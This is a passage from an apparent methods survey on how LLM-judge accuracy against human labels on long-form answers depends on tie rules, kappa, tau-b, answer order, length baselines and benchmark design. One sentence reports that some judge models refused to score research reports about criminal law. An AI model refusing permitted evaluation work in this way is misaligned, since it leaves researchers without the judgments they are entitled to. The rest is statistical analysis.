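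Outside long-form answers, agreement also rises with the quality gap. In *SABER-Math* (2026), an LLM judge compared mathematical documents by their relevance to a query. It agreed with people on 78.0% of all pairs, with half credit for ties on one side, and on 86.3% of the pairs furthest apart in relevance. Manvattira and colleagues likewise found that most of their judge's disagreements with experts occurred in close comparisons.

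A gap in a metric's own scores is a less reliable guide to difficulty. Bamberger and colleagues chose pairs of arguments with small, medium and large gaps, based on the LLM judge's earlier comparisons. People agreed on 58.4% of the small-gap pairs, 51.5% of the medium-gap pairs and 58.3% of the large-gap pairs, so a large gap did not make a pair easier for people to separate than a small one. A researcher who wants pairs of known difficulty should therefore use human labels, ideally from people who will not take part in the final test.

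### Pairs on which the experts agree

Instead of calculating a ceiling, researchers can restrict the test to pairs on which the experts agree. For ScholarQA-CS2, this raises the metric's agreement from 51.6% to 62.4%. The restriction removes labels that no metric could match, and what remains is easier to interpret. For forced choices with two labels per pair, the relation is exact:

accuracy on all labels = A × (accuracy on agreed pairs) + (1 − A)/2

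The last term is the same for every metric because any metric matches one reader and not the other on each disputed pair. In the invented example, the metric chose correctly on five of the eight agreed pairs, or 62.5%, so its accuracy over both readers' labels is 0.8 × 62.5% + 10% = 60%. Therefore, only the agreed pairs help determine which of two metrics is better.

A metric's score on only the pairs where two people agree should be compared with how well a third person would do on those same pairs. If two people agree on a share A of all pairs, and choices are forced and independent, a third person will match them on (3A − 1)/(2A) of the pairs on which they agree. For A = 0.73, this is 82%. A metric that scores 82% on the agreed pairs contradicts both experts on nearly one in five of them, but it does about as well as another person would.

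Pairs on which the experts agree can also help show which part of a metric is at fault. Hwang and colleagues compared the experts' preferences with each part of their metric. Citation precision alone matched the preferences on 42.3% of all pairs and 59.0% of the agreed pairs, so the disputed labels had made it look less useful than it was. Relevance rose only from 34.5% to 35.2%, which suggests that the relevance score has little to do with which report experts prefer.

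However, reporting only the agreed pairs would discard about 270 of the 600 pairs in the ScholarQA-CS2 study. The discarded pairs are not a random sample, and they probably include many of the close pairs that matter most for comparing versions of one system. The published figures imply that the metric matched about 38% of the labels on these pairs, where the maximum possible was 50%. When ties are allowed, a metric can miss both labels on a disputed pair, so the simple relation for forced choices no longer holds and the disputed pairs provide additional information about the metric.

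Keeping only the pairs on which experts agree also exaggerates a modest preference. In the study by Goel and colleagues, experts preferred the plans of a specially trained model in 70% of individual judgments. When the verdict was unanimous, the trained model won 31 to 2, or 94%. A 70% preference is enough to produce roughly this result, so the 94% is not evidence of a stronger one. If each of three experts independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model on every pair, all three would choose it 34% of the time and reject it 3% of the time, so it would win 93% of the unanimous verdicts.

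The size of this effect depends on the number of judges. Unanimity among five judges is a stricter filter than agreement between two, so results for "agreed pairs" in different studies are not directly comparable. A validation can avoid these problems by reporting accuracy on both all pairs and agreed pairs, with the number of pairs in each group.

### Careless judges and different values

The ceiling calculation doesn't distinguish between reasons for disagreement. Some disagreement is noise, which can occur when a judge misses a paragraph, guesses between two similar answers or clicks the wrong button. Two judges can also read equally carefully and prefer different answers because one cares more about accuracy and the other about clarity. That disagreement would persist if the same people judged the pair again, whereas noise would change.

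Xu and colleagues favour the second explanation and insist that disagreement between their experts is "not a failure" of either one. Agreement varied by field, with a Fleiss' kappa (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. Economics and physics had two experts each, and their values correspond to about 14 and 15 agreements on 20 questions per field, which leaves only about 11 disputed pairs in total. The experts' written explanations can show what each valued on a particular question, but so few cases can't establish that an expert has stable priorities.

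Hwang and colleagues looked for such priorities directly. In the two settings with criterion scores, they calculated which of each expert's own scores best matched that expert's ranking. The best matches were relevance and coverage for the expert called FancyFox, and relevance and citation recall for WoolyCat. The experts also differed in how closely their preferences followed ratings of organisation, flow, background and informativeness, none of which the metric measures. Most experts tended to prefer reports with better automatic citation scores, but GrandTiger did not.

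This is some of the best evidence that experts apply different standards, but it is limited. Each expert ranked reports for at most ten questions in these settings, which gives no more than 30 pairs, and pairs from the same ranking are not independent. Correlations from so little data would differ between five people even if they had identical values. The experts also judged different questions, and citations may matter more for some topics than for others.

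Other results suggest that human judgments contain a good deal of noise. When the ScholarQA-CS2 experts reviewed their sharpest disagreements with the metric about relevance, they seldom kept their first answer. The annotators for DeepResearch RewardBench also agreed with each other much more often after discussion. Some of them had presumably overlooked something, although some may have given in to confident colleagues.

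A better test is to ask the same person to judge the same pair again, after enough time to forget their first judgment. Let S be the share of pairs on which people repeat their own choice. If all disagreement is noise, S will be about equal to A, because a person's second judgment will differ from their first as often as another person's would. If S is clearly higher than A, people differ in lasting ways. For forced choices, S − A is twice the average variance between judges in their probability of choosing a given answer.

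Whether disagreement comes from noise or from lasting differences between people also changes the ceiling on a metric's agreement with human labels. Suppose people agree with each other on 73% of pairs (A) and with themselves on 90% when they judge a pair again (S). A metric that gives everyone the same verdict can match at most 84% of single labels, while one adapted to each person could reach between 90% and 95%, by the same formula with S in place of A. Better instructions, more time or a majority vote can reduce the effect of noise, but lasting differences require a decision about whose preferences the metric should predict.

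When readers disagree because they have lasting differences in priorities, each label records one reader's preference, and it is a mistake to treat it as a noisy measurement of which answer is better. Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of how many readers prefer each answer, but it doesn't reduce their disagreement. If 65% of specialists prefer answer A, a metric that chooses A agrees with the majority but disagrees with the other 35%. The majority preference may also change if the next study hires more practitioners and fewer academics.

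A metric can therefore be accurate for one group and poor for another, and averaging over both hides the difference. Publishing accuracy separately for each judge, with the number of pairs, would reveal it. Where each pair has many labels, researchers can also compare the metric's confidence in an answer with the share of people who prefer it. For rating scales, Elangovan and colleagues propose a similar measure that compares the spread of human ratings with the spread of a model's. However, a model's confidence needs checking, because when Elangovan and colleagues ran Claude 3 Sonnet 20 times on each item, its labels were almost as consistent on the items that divided people as on those that didn't.

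Different values can even produce majority labels that no metric can fully match if it gives each report a single score. Suppose three experts rank reports X, Y and Z from best to worst. The first ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two of the three experts prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Such a metric can match at most two of these majorities, because if it scores X above Y and Y above Z, it must also score X above Z. None of the experts has made a mistake, and adding a fourth careful expert would not remove the conflict between the first three.

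## Scoring a metric: ties, answer order and simple baselines

Even with the same human labels, a metric's published accuracy can vary by almost 20 points depending on how researchers turn its output into a choice and how they count ties.

### From scores to choices

When a metric scores each answer separately, the answer with the higher score wins, and equal scores count as a tie. Ties are common on a coarse scale, such as a count of how many of eight rubric items an answer covers, which has only nine possible values. They almost never occur when the score is an average of many fractions.

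LLM judges often use fewer distinct scores than their prompt allows. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to score chatbot answers from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 different values. When it scored answers separately, the two scores tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, but when it compared the two answers directly, it declared a tie on only 3.9%.

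With ties excluded, the separate scores agreed with the reference labels on 75.2% of pairs and the direct comparison on 81.1%. With half credit for each tie, the figures were 60.5% and 80.6%. On 3,662 pairs, the model gave both answers the same score although the reference labels favoured one. When it compared those answers directly, it nearly always chose a winner and was correct 78.5% of the time. The exact percentages may not carry over to other data, because the reference labels were quality scores supplied with the dataset and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer.

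Coarse scores also make it harder to check a judge's consistency. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts a conflict whenever the scores a judge gives two answers separately disagree with its direct comparison of them, including when the scores are equal but the comparison picks a winner. A high conflict rate may therefore result mostly from rounding.

### Three ways to count ties

Suppose people label 100 pairs. They prefer A in 40 and B in 35, and declare a tie in the other 25. A metric that never ties picks the preferred answer in 52 of the 75 decided pairs. Its accuracy depends on the rule for ties:

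- Strict matching treats a tie as a third label, which the metric must also get right. The metric scores 52/100, or 52%, and could not have scored more than 75%.
- Dropping the human ties leaves 75 pairs, and the metric scores 52/75, or 69%.
- Half credit gives the metric half a point when one side declares a tie and the other does not. It scores (52 + 12.5)/100, or 64.5%.

Rules that ignore the answers entirely give the following results on the same labels.

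| Choice | Strict matching | Dropping human ties | Half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The metric | 52% | 69% | 64.5% |
| Coin toss between A and B | 37.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Always A | 40% | 53% | 52.5% |
| Always a tie | 25% | 0% | 62.5% |

Half credit gives a surprisingly high score to a metric that calls every pair a tie. Such a metric scores 62.5%, only two points below the real metric. If people judge a share t of the pairs to be ties, it always scores (1 + t)/2, so a half-credit score means little without the human tie rate.

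People declare ties most often when two answers are close, so dropping ties removes many of the hardest pairs and makes systems look easier to tell apart than they are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 21.1% between chatbots with nearly equal win rates, and fewer ties between unequal ones.

One of the best-known results about LLM judges depends on how ties are scored. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts on short chatbot answers with votes by 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 matched 66% of the votes under strict matching and 85% with ties dropped. Half credit would give about 78%. The 85% figure supports the often-repeated claim that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time.

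Zheng and colleagues dropped GPT-4's ties as well as the human ones, which left 859 of 1,343 comparisons. GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of these. People agreed with one another 63% of the time under strict matching and 81% with ties dropped. The 85% and 81% are not directly comparable because they cover different pairs, and GPT-4's figure leaves out those it could not decide. Dropping ties also hid a difference between two ways of using GPT-4. When it scored answers separately instead of comparing them, its agreement with people was also 85% with ties dropped, but only 60% under strict matching.

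For this reason, *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judges on answers containing advertising, reports each judge's tie rate next to its agreement. Publishing the full table of counts, with human labels in the rows and the metric's choices in the columns, would be better still, because readers could then apply whichever rule they prefer.

The tie rule affects agreement between people just as much. In the ScholarQA-CS2 study, Hwang and colleagues counted a pair as a disagreement if only one of the two experts declared a tie, which gave 55.0% agreement. They report that giving half credit for these pairs raises agreement to 82.9%. That can't be right as described, because half credit on the remaining 45% of pairs would add at most 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%. The published figure would be consistent with full credit for one-sided ties if they made up 27.9% of the pairs, and half credit would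 then give about 69%.

If this reading is correct, the experts preferred opposite reports on only 17.1% of pairs, and in most of their disagreements one expert saw a difference and the other did not. The 55.0% figure is therefore a poor comparison for studies that forced judges to choose.

### Tie thresholds

Strict matching penalises metrics that rarely produce equal scores. The usual remedy is to count any score difference below a threshold as a tie. Hwang and colleagues chose the threshold that brought the metric's tie rate closest to the human tie rate, and took the smaller value if two were equally close.

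In the example with 100 pairs, this means sorting the pairs by the size of the score difference and counting the 25 pairs with the smallest differences as ties. Suppose people also tied on 10 of those 25, and the metric had been right on 8 of the other 15. The metric then loses 8 matches and gains 10, so its strict accuracy rises from 52% to 54%. It now scores the preferred answer higher in 44 pairs and lower in 16. Only the metric ties in 15 pairs, and only people tie in another 15.

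A threshold helps only if small score differences tend to occur where people see no difference. If the metric's 25 ties were spread at random, only about 6 would match human ties, and accuracy would probably drop.

*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) proposes tie calibration for machine-translation metrics. The method tries every observed score difference as the threshold for a tie and keeps the one that gives the highest strict accuracy. Metrics that tie often can then be compared fairly with metrics that never do, because each gets its best threshold. But the threshold is chosen using the human labels on the test pairs, so the resulting accuracy is somewhat optimistic, especially with few pairs. Matching the tie rate uses only one number from the labels, which leaves less room for overfitting.

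Thresholds don't always work as well on new data. Deutsch and colleagues found that a threshold chosen on English–German translations from one year worked almost as well on translations from the other year. This was not true for Chinese–English, probably because human raters judged 23% of pairs to be ties in the first year and 41% in the second. Anyone who reuses a threshold should first check that the new pairs have a similar tie rate.

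A threshold for ties can also produce verdicts that don't form a ranking. With scores of 70, 73 and 76 and a threshold of 5, the first report ties with the second and the second with the third, but the third beats the first. This is harmless when counting how many pairwise verdicts match the human preferences.

### Chance agreement and Cohen's kappa

With three labels, random guessing is right only a third of the time, so 52% under strict matching is about 19 points above chance. Chen and colleagues overlook this when they describe an average accuracy of 56.4% for LLM judges as only slightly above a random baseline of 50%. Some of their tasks allow ties, so the baseline for those tasks is below 50%.

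Some results are far below 50%. For example, GPT-5.2 scored 15% on the structure of scientific surveys when it had both a reference and a rubric. Many of the misses were probably ties or unusable outputs, which both count as errors. If the judge had instead picked the worse survey 85% of the time, reversing its verdicts would make it 85% accurate.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

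Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. *Judging the Judges* (2024) explains that pₑ is the agreement expected if both sides kept their own label frequencies but assigned the labels independently. It equals the human share of each label times the metric's share, summed over all labels.

Suppose the metric in the example picks A and B 50 times each before any threshold is applied. Then pₑ = 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.375, and κ = (0.52 − 0.375)/0.625 = 0.23. If researchers drop the human ties, pₒ is 0.693 and pₑ is about 0.5, so κ is 0.39. Kappa corrects for the number of labels, but kappas computed under different tie rules still aren't comparable.

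Kappa also slightly favors a metric whose label frequencies differ from the human ones, because the difference lowers pₑ. Scott's pi avoids this by computing pₑ from the average of the two sets of frequencies. For the same metric, it gives 0.20 instead of 0.23.

Kappa depends on how common each label is. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues introduced. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, but it was only 0.511 even though the model matched 84.9% of the labels. Chance agreement (pₑ) between similar raters is lowest when the labels are balanced, so the paper is wrong to say that a balanced mix of A, B and tie labels raises it and causes such gaps. The published figures imply that pₑ was about 0.69. With few ties, that would require one label to account for roughly four fifths of all verdicts.

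An unrelated paper with the same main title, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), reports 71.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.549 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same benchmark. This implies a pₑ of about 0.36, close to the 0.33 expected from an even split between three labels. Soumik's judge therefore has the lower raw agreement but the higher kappa, mainly because of the mix of labels.

Researchers can control much of the mix of A and B labels, because the names are arbitrary. If A always stands for the stronger system, most labels will be A, and a metric that always picks that system will have a kappa of zero. If the names are assigned at random, chance agreement without ties is about 50%, and an accuracy of 84.9% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70. Fixed names are suited to testing whether a metric can judge individual answers, while random names are suited to testing overall agreement. A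 published kappa is hard to interpret without knowing how the names were assigned.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues against using kappa to choose a judge, partly because kappa can fall towards zero when one label is rare, even if the judge handles that label well. The paper adds that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true answer is known. That point matters less for long-form answers, where the label is a reader's opinion. Still, when readers must pick a winner and the answers are named A and B at random, kappa is approximately 2 × accuracy − 1, so it adds nothing to a comparison of two metrics on the same pairs.

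### Kendall's tau-b

Some studies report Kendall's tau-b, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1. It uses four counts. C is the number of pairs on which the metric and the human both choose the same answer, and D the number on which they choose opposite answers. Tₕ counts the pairs that only the human ties, and Tₘ those that only the metric ties:

τ_b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + Tₕ)(C + D + Tₘ)]

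With the threshold, the example has C = 44, D = 16, Tₕ = 15 and Tₘ = 15, so tau-b is (44 − 16)/√(75 × 75), or 0.37. Without the threshold, it is (52 − 23)/√(100 × 75), or 0.33.

Tau-b can show whether low agreement comes from ties or from wrong choices. Hwang and colleagues found that their coverage score matched near-experts' preferences on only 25.0% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. But tau-b was 0.00, so the score's choices were unrelated to those preferences rather than opposed to them, and ties accounted for the rest of the mismatch.

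Tau-b has no term for pairs that are tied in both the human and metric scores, so a metric gets no direct credit for predicting a tie correctly. Deutsch and colleagues give an example of six translations that people scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scored them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, putting one pair in the wrong order. Another scored them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, missing all six human ties. Their tau-b values are almost identical, at 0.78 and 0.77, but strict accuracy is 93% for the first metric and 60% for the second.

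Tau-b is also undefined when the metric or the human raters tie every answer to a question, and researchers usually leave such questions out of the average. In one comparison by Deutsch and colleagues, a metric with many ties had a slightly higher tau-b than another metric, 0.281 against 0.270. But the first average covered 773 source texts and the second covered 1,133. On the same 773 texts, the second metric scored higher, at 0.296. Complete ties can easily happen with long-form answers, because each question often has only two or three answers. Strict accuracy is still defined for these questions. Anyone who reports tau-b should state how many questions the average covers.

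### Judging in both orders

Most studies run each direct comparison in both orders to offset an LLM judge's preference for one position. The researchers then check whether the judge chose the same answer both times. Metrics that score each answer separately don't need this step.

Researchers handle conflicting verdicts from the two answer orders in several ways. Zheng and colleagues count a conflict as a tie, which they consider the conservative choice. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) picks one of the two answers at random. Chen and colleagues score each order separately and average the two results, so a conflict earns half a point if the human label is A or B. Others drop the conflicting pairs.

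Suppose people chose a winner for every pair, and a judge gives the same verdict in both answer orders on 70% of pairs, with 90% of those verdicts correct. Its accuracy is 63% if researchers count the conflicting verdicts as ties and mark ties wrong. It is 78% on average if they pick a winner at random for those pairs, average the accuracy of the two orders, or give ties half credit, and 90% if they drop those pairs. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that when models judged search results, their verdicts changed with the order on about 24% to 45% of pairs, while accuracy on the remaining pairs was above 85% for every model.

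In the same study, the judge's confidence exceeded 0.95 in both orders on around 75% of the conflicting pairs, so taking the more confident verdict would have been little help in settling them.

The effect of counting conflicting verdicts as ties depends on the human labels. Soumik tested this with five judges under strict matching. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, where people could declare ties, agreement rose by 0.7 to 4.7 points compared with using a single order. On about 200 LLMBar pairs, where one answer is clearly better, agreement fell for every judge, by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

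Soumik concludes that judging in both orders is harmful on such data, but the loss mostly comes from the scoring. When the two orders disagree, a single order is still right about half the time by luck, whereas a tie is always counted as wrong if every pair has a winner. Giving ties half credit would remove the expected loss. For human labels without ties, it makes more sense to average the two orders.

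A better prompt can reduce conflicts between a judge's verdicts in the two answer orders. With a plain prompt, combining Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts from both orders gave a tie on 32.8% of pairs. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria lowered this to 12.5% and raised agreement on MT-Bench from 58.8% to 69.5%. Researchers should also record conflicts separately from pairs that the judge called a tie in both orders, because a conflict means that the judge found a difference but couldn't reliably identify the better answer.

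The alternative that takes the least compute is to run the judge once per pair, with the answers in random order. Over many pairs, neither system gains from its position. But this doesn't show how often reversing the order would change the verdict, so it suits routine use better than validation.

### Simple baselines

A metric's accuracy is hard to interpret unless readers know how a trivial rule scores on the same pairs. The most important such rule is to always choose the longer answer, because it requires no understanding of the question and often does well.

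Xu and colleagues found in 2023 that choosing the longer answer matched expert labels on 68% of 129 pairs. The best trained metric, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on earlier human preferences, scored 69%, or one more correct pair. A smaller trained model scored 67%. Pairwise agreement between the experts was 80%.

Metrics that compare an answer with a reference did worse. ROUGE scored 58%, while BERTScore and BLEURT, which use language models to measure similarity, scored 57% and 62%. These three covered only 109 pairs, because the 20 history pairs had no reference answer. If the length rule was right on all 20 history pairs, its accuracy on the rest was only about 62%, the same as BLEURT's. The human figure isn't strictly comparable either. The test is missing 11 of the original 140 pairs, probably the ones on which two experts disagreed. Those pairs would lower the experts' agreement without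 affecting the metrics' scores.

The study also tested metrics on preferences from WebGPT and from an earlier study by Krishna and colleagues.

| Answer pairs | Number | Longer answer | Always the human answer | Best metric | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, all pairs | 129 | 68% | not applicable | 69% | 80% |
| WebGPT, human and model | 637 | 52% | 61% | 62% | 73% |
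| WebGPT, two models | 1,923 | 57% | not applicable | 61% | 73% |
| Krishna, human and model | 419 | 61% | 81% | 63% | not reported |
| Krishna, two models | 370 | 48% | not applicable | 62% | not reported |

Judging by length did worse than guessing on one set, but the best metric never beat it by more than 14 points. On the human and model answers from the Krishna study, always choosing the human answer beat the best metric by 18 points. One metric, which measures how predictable a text is to the language model GPT-2, scored only 28% there, so reversing its choices would have given 72%. It probably scored so low because the machine-written answers were both more predictable and less popular.

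The length rule can score well even when readers judge carefully, because experts value completeness and a complete answer is often longer. But if a complicated metric does no better than a word count, the validation hasn't shown that the metric measures anything besides length. LLM judges may also favour length for its own sake, so the test should include pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer.

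Some researchers instead build pairs in which length doesn't help identify the better answer. *JudgeBench* (2024) takes both answers from the same model, and its correct and incorrect answers average 562 and 561 tokens. Even with nearly equal averages, the longer answer may be correct more or less than half the time, so reporting the length rule's accuracy is still useful.

Three other baselines take little effort:

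- Always choose the system that people prefer overall. In the invented example with ten questions, choosing P every time matches 60% of the two readers' labels, exactly as many as the coverage metric.
- Always give the most common label, including a tie. On the English–German translations studied by Deutsch and colleagues, calling every pair a tie scored 53.4% under strict matching, and the best metric with its own calibrated threshold scored 60.5%.
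- Hide part of the input. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) examines "sentinel" metrics for translation, one of which sees the translation but not the original text. It should rank near the bottom, but its position ranged from 6th to 16th depending on the statistic. For long-form answers, the equivalent is a judge that reads both answers without the question.

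## How accurate LLM judges are on pairs of long answers

An LLM judge's accuracy on pairs of long answers depends on the model, on what the prompt contains besides the two answers, and on how similar those answers are.

### What goes into the prompt

A prompt for comparing two answers usually contains the question, both answers under neutral labels, brief criteria for a good answer, and a format for the verdict. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) prints a typical example for answers from *SciArena*. The prompt casts the model as an expert in scientific literature synthesis and lists relevance, accuracy, clarity and appropriate use of citations as criteria. The model must then choose the better answer, with no option for a tie. One variant requires step-by-step reasoning before a final line that a program can read, and another includes an instruction to ignore length.

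Researchers can give an LLM judge a reference answer, a rubric, or both. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) split a scoring prompt into four parts (the task, a description of the data, the criteria and the output format) and tested nine arrangements with GPT-4o. Removing the criteria from the prompt cut the gain in correlation with human ratings by more than half. No arrangement was best for every system whose answers GPT-4o scored.

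### LongJudgeBench

LongJudgeBench, by Chen and colleagues, is the broadest test on long texts. It covers six datasets and seven judge models: Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-Max, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6. Qwen3-32B ran with and without its reasoning mode, which makes eight configurations. Each received a plain prompt, a rubric, a reference, or both a rubric and a reference.

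Only the creative-writing and medical-review datasets ask the judge to compare two texts directly. For research reports, the judge scores each report alone and the higher-scoring report wins. For scientific surveys, it ranks four at once. In VerifyBench, the judge only decides whether a long piece of reasoning ends in the correct answer, so the dataset doesn't involve preferences. The table gives the mean accuracy of the eight configurations, calculated from the published results.

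| Dataset | Texts and human labels | Plain prompt | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | Research reports, scored by three experts | 55% | 71% | 63% | 70% |
| RealDeepResearch | Research reports, scored by two annotators | 42% | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| SurGE, structure | Scientific surveys, ranked by two experts | 55% | 62% | 61% | 49% |
| SurGE, content | The same surveys | 58% | 49% | 54% | 53% |
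| WritingPreferenceBench | Creative writing, judged by professional evaluators | 58% | 58% | – | – |
| MA | Medical reviews, compared by eight graduate students | 52% | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| VerifyBench | Reasoning, marked correct or incorrect | 55% | 55% | 82% | 78% |

On DeepResearch Bench, the rubric raised accuracy for all eight configurations. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B without reasoning, for example, rose from 56.0% to 70.3%. The average of 71% is about what RACE, which also scores reports by criteria, achieved on the same benchmark. But on the content of surveys and on medical reviews, the rubric lowered accuracy for all eight. A rubric probably helps when it lists the qualities the human judges were scoring, as it did for DeepResearch Bench, and otherwise distracts the LLM judge.

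Part of the gain on DeepResearch Bench comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 38% to 69%, but its tau-b with the plain prompt was 0.23, so it was already right more often than wrong. If the experts' average scores never tie, the 38% and the tau-b together imply that GPT-4o-mini gave equal scores on roughly 40% of pairs and chose the better report on about 65% of the others. A rubric that combines several scores rarely produces ties, so GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on pairs it doesn't tie may have risen only from about 65% to 69%.

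Even this estimate is uncertain, because Chen and colleagues may have calculated tau-b and accuracy differently. They report a tau-b of 0.28 for GPT-4o-mini with the rubric, but 69% accuracy without human ties would require at least 0.38. However, Spearman's rank correlation with the experts rose for all eight configurations, which suggests that the rubric improved the rankings as well as breaking ties.

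The same reasoning applies to other results below 50%. With a reference, GPT-4o-mini matched the labels on 24% of pairs in RealDeepResearch, but its tau-b was 0.20. It apparently picked no winner on about 60% of pairs and was right on two thirds of the rest. On the content of surveys, however, it scored 17% with a reference and its tau-b was −0.51, so it favoured the wrong survey more often than the right one. The four surveys on a topic total about 115,000 tokens on average, which is close to GPT-4o-mini's context limit.

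Failed outputs lowered some scores too. Some prompts exceeded a model's input limit, especially when they contained a reference and a rubric as well as the texts. Some models also refused to score reports about criminal law. A developer choosing a judge needs to know about such failures, but they don't measure how well the judge compares two reports it can read.

RealDeepResearch's design may partly explain why it has the lowest average. Chen and colleagues had four systems write reports for 40 tasks under four styles of prompt, one of which was used to put superficial signs of authority and hidden logical flaws into the reports. Each task therefore has 16 reports and 120 pairs, compared with four reports and six pairs in DeepResearch Bench, which probably means that many pairs are close in quality. The annotators scored structure, presentation and bias but did not check every fact.

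Chen and colleagues conclude that references help more than rubrics, but this conclusion depends on including VerifyBench, where the judge must decide whether an answer matches the reference. On the preference datasets with results in all four settings, average accuracy was 52.2% with the plain prompt, 54.1% with a reference and 55.5% with a rubric. Excluding VerifyBench lowers the accuracy of the best configuration overall, Qwen3-Max with a reference, from 67.4% to 64.3%. The medical reviews supply only 90 comparisons and their results range from 39% to 60%, so most of these results are consistent with guessing.

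Four of the stronger models were generally less accurate at judging longer texts on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench, but not on the other three datasets. On DeepResearch Bench, they were most accurate on reports in the second-shortest quarter.

Chen and colleagues describe one failure that suggests why breadth can mislead a judge. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose molecular orientation was uncertain. The 12,000-token answer covered software commands at length but gave the orientation problem only a few sentences. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. An inflated score like this will lead to a wrong choice if the competing report is shorter and more to the point, but not if the judge inflates both scores equally.

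### LFQA-E

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on much shorter answers, of a few hundred words. Its benchmark has 1,618 questions and 7,323 pairs of answers, although the paper's conclusion gives 1,625 and 7,649. The English questions come from the Reddit forum r/explainlikeimfive, and the Chinese ones from mock university entrance exams and postgraduate exams. Each pair contains two human answers, two model answers, or one of each.

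The researchers deliberately made the pairs difficult by matching human answers with similar votes or exam marks and taking model answers from two systems of similar standing, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo. Every question has a reference answer, either the top Reddit answer or the official exam solution. Two annotators identified the key points in the reference and chose the answer that covered them better, or declared a tie. The labels therefore reflect closeness to a reference more than a reader's free preference. This should make the task easier for the LLM judges, because they see the reference too.

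The table shows accuracy under strict matching. ChatEval has several copies of a model discuss the answers, G-Eval has a model work through evaluation steps before scoring, and Auto-J is a small model trained as a judge.

| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Three further annotators with doctorates | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| ChatEval with GPT-4o | 70.7% | 49.9% |
| G-Eval with GPT-4o | 68.0% | 55.2% |
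| Auto-J | 66.8% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 | 64.8% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.3% | 57.9% |
| o1-mini | 62.9% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 53.2% |
| ROUGE | 55.5% | 49.7% |
| Longer answer | 42.8% | 52.6% |

GPT-5 has the highest average accuracy, 62.5%, but the human annotators reached 79.9%. Those annotators worked from the same instructions as the people who made the labels, so noisy labels alone don't explain the gap. The methods that do best in English are mediocre in Chinese, so a judge validated in one language needs a separate test in another.

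The judges rarely recognised ties. Of the seven models tested on pairs that people had tied, GPT-4o recognised the most, 9.2% in English and 14.6% in Chinese. Removing these pairs raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 57.5% to 63.9%, so ties explain only some of its errors.

Fan and colleagues found that most of the errors of DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini came from missing the key points in an answer or failing to penalise irrelevant or false statements. GPT-4o made a similar error on a question about how police find a fugitive. The reference began with the people the fugitive relies on. Only the second answer suggested checking friends and family, but GPT-4o credited the first with covering the fugitive's connections.

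The same researchers also tested judges on the expert labels from the 2023 study by Xu and colleagues. GPT-5 matched 68.9% of them, GPT-4o 70.0% and Qwen2.5-32B 74.2%. These figures are about 1 to 6 points above the 68% that Xu and colleagues got on most of the same pairs by always choosing the longer answer. That rule fails on the English pairs in *LFQA-E*, which may be one reason judges score lower there.

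The main test used a temperature of 1, which makes a model's outputs vary. At a temperature of 0, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy in English fell from 59.6% to 2.7%. That is far below what guessing would achieve, so most of its outputs probably contained no readable verdict rather than a wrong one. Anyone validating a judge should therefore count unreadable outputs before interpreting a low score.

### Newer models

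Most of the judges above were old models by late 2026. The strongest recent result is from *CompareDR*, in which GPT-5.5 read both research reports in full and matched the reviewer's preference on 67 of 80 pairs, or 83.75% (95% confidence interval 76% to 91%). The scoring methods of the three benchmarks that supplied the tasks matched it on only 63.75%.

GPT-5.5 was even better at picking winners than this suggests. It seems to have missed all seven of the reviewer's ties, because its published macro-F1 (an average of how well it handled each of the three labels) is too low for it to have recognised even one. It was therefore right on 67 of the 73 pairs with a human winner, or 92%. But there was only one reviewer, and the answers in some pairs had very different automatic scores, so the result shows only that a recent model can predict one careful reader's choices. It can't be compared directly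 with the 71% on DeepResearch Bench.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also agrees with humans more often when its scores for two answers are further apart. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) compares its scores for answers to scientific questions with blinded human choices. Excluding pairs that humans rated as ties, Gemini picked the human winner in 11 of 22 pairs when its scores were less than 2 points apart, 9 of 10 when they were 2 to 4 points apart, and all 29 when the gap was larger. The headline agreement of 77% is calculated by counting scores within about one point of each other as a tie, a threshold the researchers chose because it gave the highest agreement on the same pairs.

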